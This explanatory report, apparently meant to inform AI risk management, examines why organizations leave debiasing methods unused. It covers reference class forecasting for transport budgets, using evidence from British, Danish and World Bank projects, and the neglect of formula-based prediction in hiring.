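# Why organizations leave known debiasing methods unused, and what that predicts for AI risk management

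## Bias-correction methods and what adopting one involves

A debiasing method is a procedure for removing a systematic error from a judgment or forecast. Some are simple, such as looking up how long similar projects took or rating applicants with a fixed formula instead of an overall impression. Psychologists have known for decades that people err in predictable directions and that such procedures can help. Many organizations that know the procedures still do not use them, and others follow the steps but then make the same decision they would have made without them.

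In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to design a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making and write a textbook for it. The team included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to give the Ministry of Education a finished draft. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months.

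Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others', recalled that about 40% had never finished. As far as he could remember, the rest had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The members debated for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight years to finish, by which time the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used it.

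Eight years falls within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls the match a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. One expert's memory is a small sample in any case. The story matters because a few questions gave the team a better forecast than their own, and they did nothing differently. In an earlier account, Kahneman added that no one even questioned whether Fox's figures applied to them. Why would people with professional training in forecasting leave such a forecast unused?

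### Inside views, outside views and two kinds of error

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named the two kinds of forecast made in that room. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. The team extrapolated from the number of chapters it planned and the time the first two had taken. But the early chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team was probably at its most enthusiastic when it wrote them. An outside view is a forecast based on the results of similar past cases, which together form the reference class.

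The outside view allows for delays without anyone having to foresee their causes. No one could have listed in advance the illnesses, divorces and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the textbook. But earlier teams had met troubles too, so their completion times already included such delays. A forecaster starts from those times and then adjusts for the details of the case. Kahneman compares this to guessing a woman's height by starting from the average for women in her city, then adjusting upward on learning that her son is the star center of his school's basketball team. Similarly, Fox's low rating of the textbook team called for a forecast slightly worse than the other teams' record.

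The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of a planned action and to overestimate its benefits. People can commit it even when they know how similar projects went. Buehler (1994) describes it as combining rather pessimistic general beliefs with optimistic judgments about the particular task. Fox fits this description closely, since he knew how curriculum projects go but still guessed about two years for his own.

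Forecasts can also be too optimistic because forecasters skew them on purpose. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) distinguishes two sources of error in the estimates for large projects. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to judge future events more favorably than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits so that a project wins approval over its competitors. An auditor who sees only that a tunnel cost a third more than planned cannot tell which of the two caused the overrun. The distinction still matters because planners who are honestly mistaken may welcome a correction that planners who are misleading the ministry will resist.

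Other sources define optimism bias differently. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, defines it as a demonstrated systematic tendency to be over-optimistic about costs, benefits and duration, without mentioning motive. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) quotes an older Treasury definition, in which the term means only how far actual costs and durations exceed the estimates. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that he used the term for optimism from any source, honest or intentional, but he had used it differently in his 2011 book, which listed it among the cognitive biases. From here on, this report uses the term in Flyvbjerg's narrow sense and treats strategic misrepresentation as separate.

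"Debiasing" has a wide and a narrow sense. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, apply it to techniques that bring judgment closer to an objective standard, including replacing a person's judgment with an equation. Giving someone a new fact does not qualify, because they may already have been judging as well as possible with the facts they had. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reserve the word for training, warnings and feedback that act on the decision maker's own thinking. The wide sense is more useful for organizations, because the methods they neglect are mostly procedures.

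### The methods

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner gathers the results of comparable finished projects, places the new project in that distribution and adjusts the estimate accordingly. For costs, the adjustment is usually an uplift, a percentage added to the estimate to reach a chosen probability of staying within budget.

Mechanical prediction combines information by a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum of an applicant's grades and test scores, whereas in holistic prediction a person combines the information in their head. Soll and colleagues report that simple formulas outperform expert judgment across a wide range of settings, even when every input gets the same weight. A formula can include human impressions if someone first records them as numbers, as doctors and midwives do with the Apgar score for newborns.

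With scored forecasts, people state probabilities and someone later compares them with what happened. A common formula, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% therefore earns a penalty of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Prediction markets serve a similar purpose. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as a probability. A nine-year study described by Soll and colleagues shows why such checks are needed. Chief financial officers gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, but the ranges contained it 33% of the time.

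Checklists are the simplest of these tools. They set in advance the steps or questions a team must go through before it acts. The best known, the World Health Organization (WHO) 19-item surgical checklist, has staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

### Four stages of adoption

Medical researchers have thought more than most about what adopting a method involves, because guidelines often fail to change what doctors do. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, used a 1996 model in which physicians must become aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. They reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found that some physicians dropped out at each step, with median adherence of 34%.

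Forecasting needs a slightly different sequence. A doctor who follows a treatment guideline has thereby made the decision. A forecasting method yields only a number, and a manager can produce the number with great care and then disregard it. For debiasing methods the useful stages are these:

1. Knowing the method: the people responsible have heard of it and understand roughly what it does.
2. Endorsing it: they, or a body that speaks for them, accept it as good practice.
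3. Carrying it out: someone performs the whole procedure on real cases.
4. Letting the result change a decision: a different result would have led to a different choice.

Kahneman's team got through the first three steps, at least informally, and stopped before the fourth. Something similar can happen on a much larger scale. A critic of HS2, the British high-speed railway, wrote on a London School of Economics blog that the government started with the highest suggested adjustment for optimism, then reduced it step by step as planners mapped risks and worked to mitigate them. The critic objects that this lets the optimism back in. Under *The Green Book 2026*, officials should lower the adjustment in proportion to the risk they have prevented, so reducing it is not wrong in itself. But if they count a plan to prevent a risk as having prevented it, they can carry out the method and still end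 up near their first estimate.

Published adoption rates vary widely, largely because researchers measure different stages of adoption. The American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, so a survey of professional bodies would count the United States as an adopter. Yet Flyvbjerg reports that none of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast. Most of that work predates the endorsement, but Park found that the method had still not caught on in the country sixteen years after the endorsement.

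Hospitals can adopt a surgical checklist and still skip parts of it. In a Colorado survey, over 90% of responding hospitals reported that they had implemented the state's version of the checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then had operating-room staff in ten hospitals discreetly watch 854 operations. Teams verified the patient and the procedure in 95 to 99% of cases, but they discussed expected blood loss in 19% and the likely length of the operation in 16%. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynecologic surgery, found the mandatory form in 93% of patients' charts but every item ticked in only 22%. Organization theorists call this decoupling, which means that people formally adopt a rule or document but keep working as before. Biffl and colleagues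 allow that some of the skipping may have been sensible, because a team that works together every day hardly needs introductions.

Few studies measure several stages of adoption in the same people. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines* (Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2014) did so for seven recommendations among 399 Indonesian general practitioners. Depending on the recommendation, 66 to 91% of the doctors knew it, 41 to 87% agreed with it, 48 to 68% reported generally following it, and 2 to 45% adhered to it. The last drop is partly due to a strict definition, since the researchers counted doctors as adherent only if they could also name a system they used to promote or monitor the practice. Doctors also did not always go through the stages in order. More of them used a quick blood-glucose test for diagnosis than agreed with the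 advice to rely on it, apparently because the fasting test they preferred was harder to arrange.

The fourth stage is the hardest to observe. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on how clinicians use evidence, points out that a doctor may consult a guideline, judge correctly that it does not fit the patient and set it aside. Anyone who measures only adherence will record this as a failure. Likewise, a manager who reads a pessimistic outside-view forecast and proceeds may have weighed it properly. A single decision seldom shows whether the forecast was considered, but over many decisions one can check whether projects with worse forecasts are more likely to be cancelled, scaled down or given larger budgets.

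### Three rival explanations

Perhaps the methods do not work well enough to be worth the trouble. The experimental evidence is thinner than much writing on bias suggests. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. Of the 32 that tested debiasing, narrowly defined, five took place in the field. Only two of the 100 concerned groups, although committees make many important organizational decisions. The review excluded complex decision-support systems, so it is weak evidence about the more formal methods. Checklists have also had mixed results. According to Biffl and colleagues, large community hospitals in Ontario reported near-perfect compliance but saw no fall in deaths or complications. If staff were ticking boxes without doing the checks, however, the result doesn't show whether the checklist works. Park also lists objections to reference class forecasting: records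 of past projects may be poor, and managers tend to spend a generous contingency simply because it is there. If this explanation is right, organizations often have good reason not to use these methods, and we would expect use to be highest where the evidence is strongest.

People may also misjudge methods that work. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect past statistics. Someone who believes a project has no real precedents will see little point in looking for them. Soll and colleagues note that people also spot biases more readily in others than in themselves, which makes it easy to endorse a correction for everyone else. If such misjudgments explain why methods go unused, training, demonstrations and a visible track record should increase their use.

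People may also understand a method well and have reasons not to want it. The clearest case is strategic misrepresentation, since a sponsor who needs a low estimate has no use for a procedure that produces a high one. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, expects such motives to dominate in big projects under strong political pressure and honest error to dominate in small ones. But the reasons need not be dishonest. Kahneman's colleagues had spent a year of Fridays on their textbook when an accurate forecast gave them good reason to stop. They continued, and in his words "gave up rationality rather than the enterprise". Where people have such reasons, better evidence and more training should change little. Use should depend on who gains and who loses from an accurate answer, and people ordered to apply the method are likely to carry out its steps without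 the result changing anything.

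## How reference class forecasting works and how accurate it is

Unlike many debiasing methods, reference class forecasting has been tested outside the laboratory. Governments have applied it to road and rail projects, and researchers have compared the budgets with the final costs. These comparisons matter because poor forecasts would be enough to explain why organizations neglect the method.

### The three steps

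Flyvbjerg divides the procedure into three steps:

1. Choose the reference class. It must contain enough past projects for meaningful statistics, but only projects that are truly comparable with the new one.
2. Build the distribution. For each past project, the forecaster compares the final cost with the estimate, then works out what share of the class overran by no more than 10%, no more than 20% and so on.
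3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate to match.

In the third step, the forecaster normally treats the new project as an ordinary member of the class. Managers may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of the earlier projects did. A detailed plan hardly counts as evidence, because those planners had detailed plans too.

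The uplift comes from the distribution of past overruns. If a share *p* of past projects overran by no more than *u*, then a budget of (1 + *u*) times the base estimate would have been enough for that share of them. For the UK Department for Transport's 2004 guidance, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected data on 172 finished road projects. Of these, 80% had overrun by 32% or less, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget adds 32% to the base estimate. The planner would add 15% for a 50% chance and 45% for a 90% chance. Rail projects had larger overruns, and their uplifts for 50%, 80% and 90% chances were 40%, 57% and 68%.

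Flyvbjerg recommended the 80% or 90% level for an owner with a single project and no further funds. For an investor with many projects, he recommended the 50% level, because savings on some would pay for overruns on others. That works only if savings and overruns are similar in size, but usually a few projects overrun enormously. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) advise investors with many projects to use the average overrun instead of the median.

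The median and average overrun can differ widely. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) analyzed 5,303 IT projects. The median overrun was zero, but the average was 42%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end. If its projects were of similar size, a department that added nothing to its IT budgets would stay within most of them but still overspend heavily in total.

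### Edinburgh Tram Line 2

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004. A company owned by the City of Edinburgh Council was promoting a tram line with a base cost of £255 million. It had added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. A committee of the Scottish Parliament hired the engineering firm Ove Arup to review the business case.

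Arup thought that the promoter had prepared the estimate rigorously, with a database of costs and comparisons with other British light railways. It noted £46 million of possible further costs, for renewals and for the risk of low revenue. Then it applied the rail uplifts to the base cost:

- For a 50% chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
- For an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

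The line needed a 40% uplift for an even chance of staying within budget, so with the promoter's 25% it was more likely than not to exceed it. Arup suspected that its own totals were also too low, because the uplifts came from projects at the point of final approval and the tram line was at a much earlier stage, when more can still go wrong. The department's guidance allowed a smaller uplift for projects with strong evidence of better risk mitigation, but Arup found no such evidence for the tram line.

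Critics later cited the Edinburgh tram as a failure of the method because it cost more than the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that if a forecast has an 80% chance of covering the cost, one project in five should exceed it, and that the planners had meanwhile gone back to conventional estimating. The first point is correct, but for the same reason, a single project that stays within an 80% forecast does little to support the method. Checking whether the stated chances are right requires a large number of forecasts.

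### Choosing the class

Arup's totals also depended on which projects counted as similar to a tram line. The 2004 rail class grouped light rail with metros, conventional railways and high-speed lines. It had 46 projects, three of them British. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database includes Flyvbjerg's, later rebuilt the classes using many more projects.

| Class | Projects, 2004 | Uplift for 50% / 80%, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Uplift for 50% / 80%, 2020 |
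|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

The choice of reference class can change whether a budget seems adequate. Recalculating the Edinburgh case with the 2020 rail figures gives a budget of £303 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £408 million for an 80% chance. The 80% figure is close to the 2004 one, but the 50% figure is now below the promoter's £320 million. The promoter's budget therefore seems to have a slightly better than even chance of being enough, when in 2004 it seemed to have a less than even chance. The larger class behind the 2020 figures didn't exist in 2004, and Arup used the best figures available.

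The 2020 data also bear on Arup's worry about the early stage of the plans. In the rail class, the 50% uplift is 19% at every stage of approval, but the 80% uplift rises from 60% at the final business case to 121% at the earliest stage. With the 121% uplift, an 80% budget for the tram would have been about £564 million. Estimating from early plans apparently doesn't increase the typical railway's overrun, but it makes the risk of a very large one much higher.

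Adding projects to a reference class makes it more reliable if they are similar, but less relevant if they are not. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a study by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam of 52 projects. Matching projects on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate, but the results were less reliable because the classes were smaller.

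Statistical tests help with this choice but don't settle it. Oxford Global Projects kept bridges and tunnels in one class because their overruns did not differ significantly. It left out 5,294 finished projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, because most were small maintenance and enhancement jobs, with a median cost of £650,000. The tests disagreed on whether British and foreign roads had different cost overruns. Three found a significant difference and one did not. The consultancy recommended a British class, which lowers the 80% uplift for roads from 47% to 37%, a reduction of £10 million on a £100 million road. It had only 18 British railway projects, fewer than the 20 it considers the minimum, so it recommended the international class for British railways.

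These decisions were reasonable, but a planner who wants a low figure could make them differently. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend writing down the criteria for including projects and having a separate team adjust the original estimate. They also propose an experiment to measure the problem directly, in which several managers each choose a reference class from the same historical data. Until someone runs it, we don't know how much of a typical uplift reflects the forecaster's discretion.

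Some projects have no obvious reference class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan, as described in the review, propose comparing fusion plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Advanced AI raises the same difficulty. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that new technology makes the choice of class harder but points out that most projects are new only to the people planning them. For example, a city may be building its first metro, but many other cities have already built one.

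### British projects after 2003

Park ran the largest test of the method on real budgets. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and Park compared 39 British transport projects approved after that date and finished before 2019 with 68 American projects from the same period, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. In that technique, a computer draws possible values for the uncertain parts of an estimate many thousands of times and adds up the results. Each project cost over $100 million, and together they were worth about $91 billion.

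The British projects overran by 5% on average. An earlier study for the Treasury by the consultancy Mott MacDonald had found an average overrun of 38% across 50 large public procurements. The Department for Transport sets budgets that should be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the British projects stayed within them. American rules call for a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% of the American projects did. After raising the British budgets to the 70% standard, Park found that British projects came in 5% under budget on average and American ones 8% over.

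The drop from 38% to 5% is the weaker of the two results because it compares different projects chosen by different researchers. Park could not assemble an earlier sample because British departments had not kept the records, so the 38% comes from Mott MacDonald, which looked at public procurement in general, while Park looked only at transport. For privately financed projects, the average overrun rose from 1% to 9%, but this may well be chance because there were only 11 projects before and eight after.

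Both of Park's comparisons leave out projects cancelled before completion, which probably include many of the worst. They also measure overruns from the budget at construction approval, when design was complete. Park notes that much of the cost growth happens before then. A railway whose estimate doubles during planning and then holds steady would count as a success.

A fall in overruns does not show that projects became cheaper, because a larger budget lowers overruns by itself. Suppose officials had added 31% to the budget of each of the 50 earlier projects and changed nothing else. The average overrun would have fallen from 38% to 5%, because 1.38 divided by 1.31 is about 1.05. Every project would have cost the same, and the planners would have been no better at telling which ones would go wrong. If managers spend a generous reserve because they have it, costs may even rise while overruns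 fall.

The spread of the British results suggests that the improvement was mainly of this kind. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual projects strayed from the average, was 40 percentage points. One project came in 58% under budget and another 176% over. The American results were less scattered, with a standard deviation of 27 points. A uniform uplift could hardly have reduced the spread, since it raises every road estimate by the same proportion and can't be used to predict which of two roads will be the expensive one.

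For many decisions, correcting the average is enough. A minister deciding whether a road is worth building needs to know that roads estimated at £100 million tend to cost more than that, even if nobody can predict what this one will cost. By that standard, the British budgets did well. If the true chance of staying within budget were 50%, 39 projects would produce a result as good as 62% about one time in ten, so the figure is consistent with the target. The American shortfall is much too large to be due to chance.

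The comparison between the countries also has weaknesses. Park has no American figures from before 2003 and relies on earlier findings that British and American projects performed alike. The difference in average overrun is not statistically significant at the usual level for roads alone, which make up 35 of the 39 British projects. The study therefore supports the method for large roads but barely tests it on British railways.

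### A Danish railway and the World Bank's dams

The best-known failure of reference class forecasting happened in Denmark. In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to Rail Net Denmark, which manages the country's railway infrastructure, to replace every signaling system on the network. Rail Net Denmark had used reference class forecasting to set the budget. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) reports that the work went to plan at first, but in November 2015 Rail Net Denmark admitted to difficulties, and its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the program's director soon resigned. Over the next two years the new management announced that the project would use up its whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than promised.

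Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate and argues that no technique could have removed the bias. In his account, an estimate comes from interactions among many people, documents and tools, and could not exist without the partial view each contributes. This may describe well how officials arrive at a number, but it does not follow that all numbers are equally wrong. One project also cannot show whether budgets made with the method are more or less accurate than budgets made without it. As with Edinburgh, even a good method will produce some failures like this one.

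The Danish case exposes a gap in the statistical studies. If spending had stopped when the reserve ran out, a researcher comparing the final cost with the approved budget would have recorded a success and missed the delay and the reduced ambitions. Managers can keep to a cost forecast by delivering less, and we cannot tell from Park's figures how often British managers did so.

Another objection is that an accurate cost forecast can still lead to worse decisions. In *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) examined how the method might have changed the World Bank's decisions on 57 hydropower projects it financed between 1975 and 2015. They found that it would have stopped some dams that cost more than they were worth, but also some worthwhile ones, and that the benefits lost from the worthwhile dams were larger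 than the losses avoided.

This can happen when planners correct the cost estimate but not the benefit estimate. Suppose a dam has estimated costs of $100 million and estimated benefits of $130 million. A 40% uplift raises the cost estimate to $140 million, so the bank rejects the dam. If the dam would have cost exactly $140 million but brought benefits of $180 million, the bank has forgone a net gain of $40 million despite a perfect cost forecast. Such cases seem to have been common among the bank's dams. According to *A test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand principle*, 75% of the hydropower projects studied were more successful than anticipated. *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* puts the real rate of return at 15.4% before environmental benefits.

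Railway forecasts tend to overstate benefits. In Flyvbjerg's data, passenger numbers fell short of the forecasts by 51% on average. Correcting only a railway's costs therefore leaves the appraisal too favorable, whereas for the World Bank's dams it made the appraisal too harsh. The obvious remedy is to forecast benefits from a reference class as well. The Treasury's rule covers benefits and completion times, but Park reports that the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs.

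### Bias, error and complexity

The longest-running dispute about the method concerns why projects overrun. Peter Love and several co-authors, including Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto, argue that much of the overrun comes from complexity, changes in what clients ask for and the limits of foresight. As Cantarelli and colleagues summarize the critique, estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The original research on optimism tested individuals in laboratories, but large projects are usually estimated by teams, which may correct some of their members' biases. The critics also object that an uplift deals with the result of past failures and ignores their causes. In a 2022 paper, Ika, Love and Pinto took a middle position, that bias and error together explain poor estimates.

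Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied to an earlier and much harsher version of this critique, in which Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui had called their findings "fake news". Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes of scope, difficult ground and bad weather raise costs. But they argue that the root cause of overruns is that planners know such things happen and still underestimate them in project after project. They also argue that honest errors should leave about as many projects under budget as over. In their data, 86% of transport projects went over budget, as did 95% of the 58 Australian projects in a study by Love himself.

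That is strong evidence against purely random error, but weaker evidence for a psychological or political cause, because costs have more room to rise than to fall. A tunnel can cost three times its estimate, but its cost can't drop below zero. A planner who honestly reports the most likely cost will therefore tend to overrun more often than not. Researchers on the other side have also inferred causes from too little evidence. Cantarelli and colleagues point to Batselier and Vanhoucke, who found no sign of optimism bias in the project they studied and attributed its overrun to strategic misrepresentation, without direct evidence for that either.

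The causes of overruns matter little for the accuracy of the forecasts, because the record of past overruns already reflects every cause. Even if Love and his co-authors are right about the causes, reference class forecasting can still correct for the average overrun.

Reference class forecasting does not identify what causes overruns, so a manager cannot learn from an uplift how to prevent one. The method also relies on the future resembling the past, and Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. Love and his co-authors press this point by distinguishing risks, whose frequency one can measure, from uncertainties that no data set contains.

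The two sides also disagree about whether more information about a project improves estimates. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui expect it to, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to a gambler hoping to beat a casino by studying how the games work. Each side seems to be right about a different stage of a project. In a study of 420 Turkish public buildings that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that reference class forecasting did best before the design existed. Once there was a detailed design, statistical models based on that design did better. Oxford Global Projects similarly advises planners to rely on past projects early on and to move to a detailed risk analysis as the plans become more definite.

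### When doubt is a good reason not to use the method

Cantarelli and colleagues are well placed to judge the evidence because Chantal Cantarelli co-wrote Flyvbjerg's reply and Pinto co-wrote the critique with Ika and Love. They find substantial evidence that reference class forecasting makes estimates of project costs more accurate, but also enough conflicting results to say that "the 'jury' may still be out" on how well it works. Many of the favorable studies cover only one project or a narrow group of them. In the only direct comparison with risk-based estimating, which builds up a contingency from a project's individual risks, risk-based estimating did better, though the sample was small.

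Some organizations have good reasons not to use reference class forecasting. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no urgent need for it, because the national road administration's existing forecasts already worked well. A chemical company had too few projects of too many kinds to form useful reference classes. Outside engineering, the evidence is very thin. Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma reported in 2017 that they had found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness there. An organization also has reason to be careful if it can correct only its cost forecasts and works in a field where benefits usually exceed the forecast.

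Most of the other doubts are reasons to use the method differently. If forecasters disagree about the right class, they can calculate the uplift for two or three classes and show the decision maker all of them. Because a project's details are also informative, they can combine the method with a conventional estimate, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend. Neither doubt justifies approving a large road or railway without looking up what similar ones cost. Where a database exists, checking it takes little work, and the decision maker can still overrule the result.

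American road agencies don't use reference class forecasting, even though roads have the largest reference class of any transport project and supply most of Park's data. This suggests that doubts about accuracy don't explain the neglect, because road builders should have the fewest doubts. Park reports that the US Department of Transportation would consider adding other estimating methods once someone has sufficiently validated them. That condition is fair, but the simulations behind the department's existing budgets wouldn't meet it either. Those budgets were set to give projects a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% did.

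## Why decision makers resist fixed rules

Doubts about accuracy are even harder to justify for mechanical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared formulas with human judges in areas such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Researchers have repeated the comparison many times since, including in hiring and clinical assessment. Most people who choose employees or assess patients still combine information in their heads.

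### A rule and a manager choose between three candidates

Suppose a company has three candidates for one job. Each has taken a test and had an interview, and the company has converted both results to a scale from 1 to 5. An equal-weight rule adds the two scores.

| Candidate | Test | Interview | Rule: sum of the two | Manager's overall impression, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |
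| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The rule picks A. The manager combines the scores holistically, and for A and B the result is close to the average of each candidate's two scores. But C interviewed so well that the manager blames the poor test on nerves and ignores it, so C gets the job.

The manager might reply that interviews matter more than tests, but a rule can give interviews more weight. If the test has weight *t* and the interview weight *i*, A scores 5*t* + 4*i* and C scores 2*t* + 5*i*, so C wins only if *i* is more than three times *t*. The manager did not apply that weighting to A and B, and a fixed rule prevents this kind of inconsistency.

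Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, stress that a rule still needs experts to decide what to measure. Equal weights often predict almost as well as weights from a statistical analysis, provided that each predictor correlates positively with the outcome and with the other predictors. Equal weights can make predictions worse when one predictor is much stronger than the rest, because the weak predictors dilute its effect.

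Many practitioners say they use both methods. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) argues that this is absurd. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Likewise, the company above has one job to fill, so it must choose between A and C.

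### How much accuracy holistic judgment loses

In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average in those studies, and did better far more often than they did worse.

The best figures for hiring and admissions come from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues that covers 25 samples from 17 studies. To compare formulas and human judges fairly, the researchers did not let a formula use information the judges lacked, though the judges sometimes had more. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect prediction.

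| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Predictions made with a formula account for about 19% of the differences in job performance between people, compared with 8% for holistic judgment, based on squared correlations. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a company hiring three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system when it combines applicants' results holistically rather than with a formula.

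The size of the formula's advantage is less certain than its direction. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts somewhat worse for another, and the strictest correction for this eliminated the advantage for two of the five outcomes. Before that correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings predicted better.

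When researchers fit a formula to a judge's past ratings, the formula consistently predicts better than the judge. It uses the judge's own average weights but applies them the same way every time. The judge's departures from those weights therefore do more harm than good, although they could in principle help if the judge noticed things that the formula misses.

### How rarely specialists use rules

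In 1987 Ann Marie Ryan and Paul Sackett surveyed 163 members of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, who should know this research better than anyone else in hiring. Only 2.5% of them, about four people, used mechanical prediction when they assessed individuals. Another 41.8% looked at a formula's prediction and then made their own judgment, and 55.7% used only holistic judgment.

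Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, brought the picture up to date with two surveys of people who make hiring decisions. The first reached 93 people, nearly all German, and the second 230, mostly American. Some form of holistic judgment was the usual method for 87% of the first group and 82% of the second. Respondents who did not always use a rule could tick any number of reasons:

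| Reason for not using a rule | First survey (86 people) | Second survey (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| I use information I can't or don't want to put into numbers | 35% | 18% |
| No rule is available | 30% | 16% |
| Colleagues or supervisors don't accept rules | 24% | 28% |
| A rule plus my own judgment works best | 21% | 23% |
| I don't believe rules give better decisions | 20% | 25% |
| Using my own judgment is my professional duty | 16% | 23% |
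| I wasn't aware that rules give better decisions | 14% | 20% |
| A rule restricts my autonomy | 9% | 23% |
| A rule lowers my professional status | 3% | 23% |

The first survey deserves more trust because more of its respondents could tell the two methods apart. After reading an explanation of both, respondents had to say which one the decision maker was using in each of three short scenarios, or that they couldn't tell. In the first survey 43% got all three right, compared with only 7% in the second, even though 90% of the graduates said they had covered the distinction in their studies. Random guessing would have produced about 4%. But about half the first survey's respondents belonged to a group interested in evidence-based hiring, so ordinary recruiters may use rules even less.

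The two most common reasons in the first survey are practical. They would be good reasons if a rule required a large database and a statistician, but the rule in the example above required only addition. Neumann and colleagues suspect that people overestimate how hard it is to design a rule. In two focus groups they ran with 21 Dutch practitioners, mostly psychologists, one participant objected that a company may fill a given position only once or twice a year and so cannot develop a rule for it. Kuncel and colleagues had already answered this objection by pointing out that a company without its own data can take the weights from published research or ask several experts to set them.

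Other participants said that their cases were too complex for a rule, or that a rule ignores the individual. One said that holistic judgment can also be transparent, because a psychologist can explain exactly how they reached a conclusion. That is true, but explaining each conclusion doesn't ensure that the psychologist assessed all the candidates in the same way.

Surveys like these record the reasons people are aware of and willing to admit, while experiments can test causes that people would not report.

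### The hope of a perfect forecast

In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, Scott Highhouse (2008) attributes resistance to fixed rules to two unspoken beliefs: that near-perfect prediction of job performance is possible in theory, and that experience makes people better at it. Anyone who holds the first belief will see a formula's errors as faults that a good judge could avoid. But the formulas in Kuncel's meta-analysis left about 81% of the variance in job performance unexplained, and the judges' predictions left even more. Highhouse argues for his explanation without testing it in an experiment, but later experiments are consistent with it.

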